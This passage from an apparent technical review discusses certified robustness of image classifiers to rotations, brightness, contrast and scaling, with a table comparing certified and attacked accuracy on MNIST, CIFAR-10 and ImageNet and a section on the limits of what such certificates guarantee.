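Pixel noise also lowers accuracy. For ImageNet rotations, the best of three noise levels (σ = 0.5) gave 30.4% certified accuracy, but clean accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Doubling the noise reduced certified accuracy to 20.0%, because the network then misclassified too many images to begin with. Smoothing over brightness alone kept 72.2% clean accuracy.

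### Certified and attacked accuracy

Li and colleagues also attacked their smoothed classifiers with random trials, an adaptive random search and PGD. The table lists the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks. Each row uses 500 test images, and each image's certificate has 99.9% confidence.

| Data | Change | Certified | Attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | brightness ±0.4 | 87.0% | 87.2% | 42.6% |
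| ImageNet | brightness ±0.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet | brightness ±0.4, contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | rotation ±50° | 97.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 69.2% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet | scale ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Barring the small chance of false certificates, the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy on these images lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. These two figures are nearly equal for brightness but 7.4 points apart for rotation on ImageNet, where a better attack or a better proof could narrow the gap.

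The ordinary network has no certificate, so its figures are only upper bounds on its robust accuracy. Even so, the last two rows show little practical benefit from smoothing. Under attack, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was about as accurate as the ordinary one for rotation and 13 points less accurate for scaling. It was also much less accurate on clean images. Li and colleagues explain that either change alone is too weak to change most of the ordinary classifier's predictions on ImageNet.

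On one graphics processor, certification usually took less than 100 seconds per MNIST image, less than 200 per CIFAR-10 image and between 200 and 2,000 per ImageNet image. A smoothed classifier is also slow to use because it averages over many random copies of the image for each prediction, up to 10,000 according to Yang and colleagues. A network with a certificate from DeepG or certified training needs only one pass per prediction.

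### The scope of a certificate

A certificate covers one image, one transformation model G and one range. It holds against any adversary within that range, but robustness outside it is unproven. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, for example, a classifier certified against blur, shifts, brightness and contrast scored 21.9%. AugMix scored 25.7%, although the same method could not certify it on any ImageNet images.

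Separate certificates for rotation and brightness do not guarantee robustness to both together, because an image can withstand each change alone and fail under the combination. With rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.4% when Li and colleagues added brightness shifts of up to 0.2, and to 55.2% when they also allowed a little pixel noise. The work on certified training used tiny ranges for combinations. On CIFAR-10, combining 1% of scale, 1 degree of rotation, 1% of contrast and a brightness shift of 0.001 left 42.3% certified. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) considers combinations in which several geometric changes affect several objects in the same view.

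Rolling a camera rotates the picture in its own plane, but tilting it up (pitch) or turning it sideways (yaw) changes the perspective, which a flat rotation cannot imitate. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* tests networks from a verification competition on camera rotations of up to 5 degrees. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 69% of cases for roll, 10% for pitch and 7% for yaw. On the German traffic signs of GTSRB, it certifies none for any of these movements, but 178 runs reached the time limit, so some of those cases may be robust even though the method did not prove it.

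If G is a trained generator, the proof covers only images G can produce. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) reports bounds about 40% narrower than DeepG's for rotated and shifted digits, but they apply to rotations produced by the generator rather than those computed by the formula.

Certified accuracy is an average over a sample of test images. If 65 of 100 images have certificates, the share among all images of the same kind could plausibly be from 55% to 74%. The figure gives no guarantee for images from another camera or country.

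A deployed system receives a picture that may already be rotated, and it does not have the original. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that proving robustness around the rotated picture does not imply that the original would get the same label. If the picture was rotated by 10 degrees, rotating it back interpolates the pixels a second time and gives a slightly blurred copy of the original. A certificate over ±30 degrees around the received picture covers that copy, but not necessarily the original. The system also does not know the correct label, so it can prove only that its prediction stays the same over those angles, not that it is correct.
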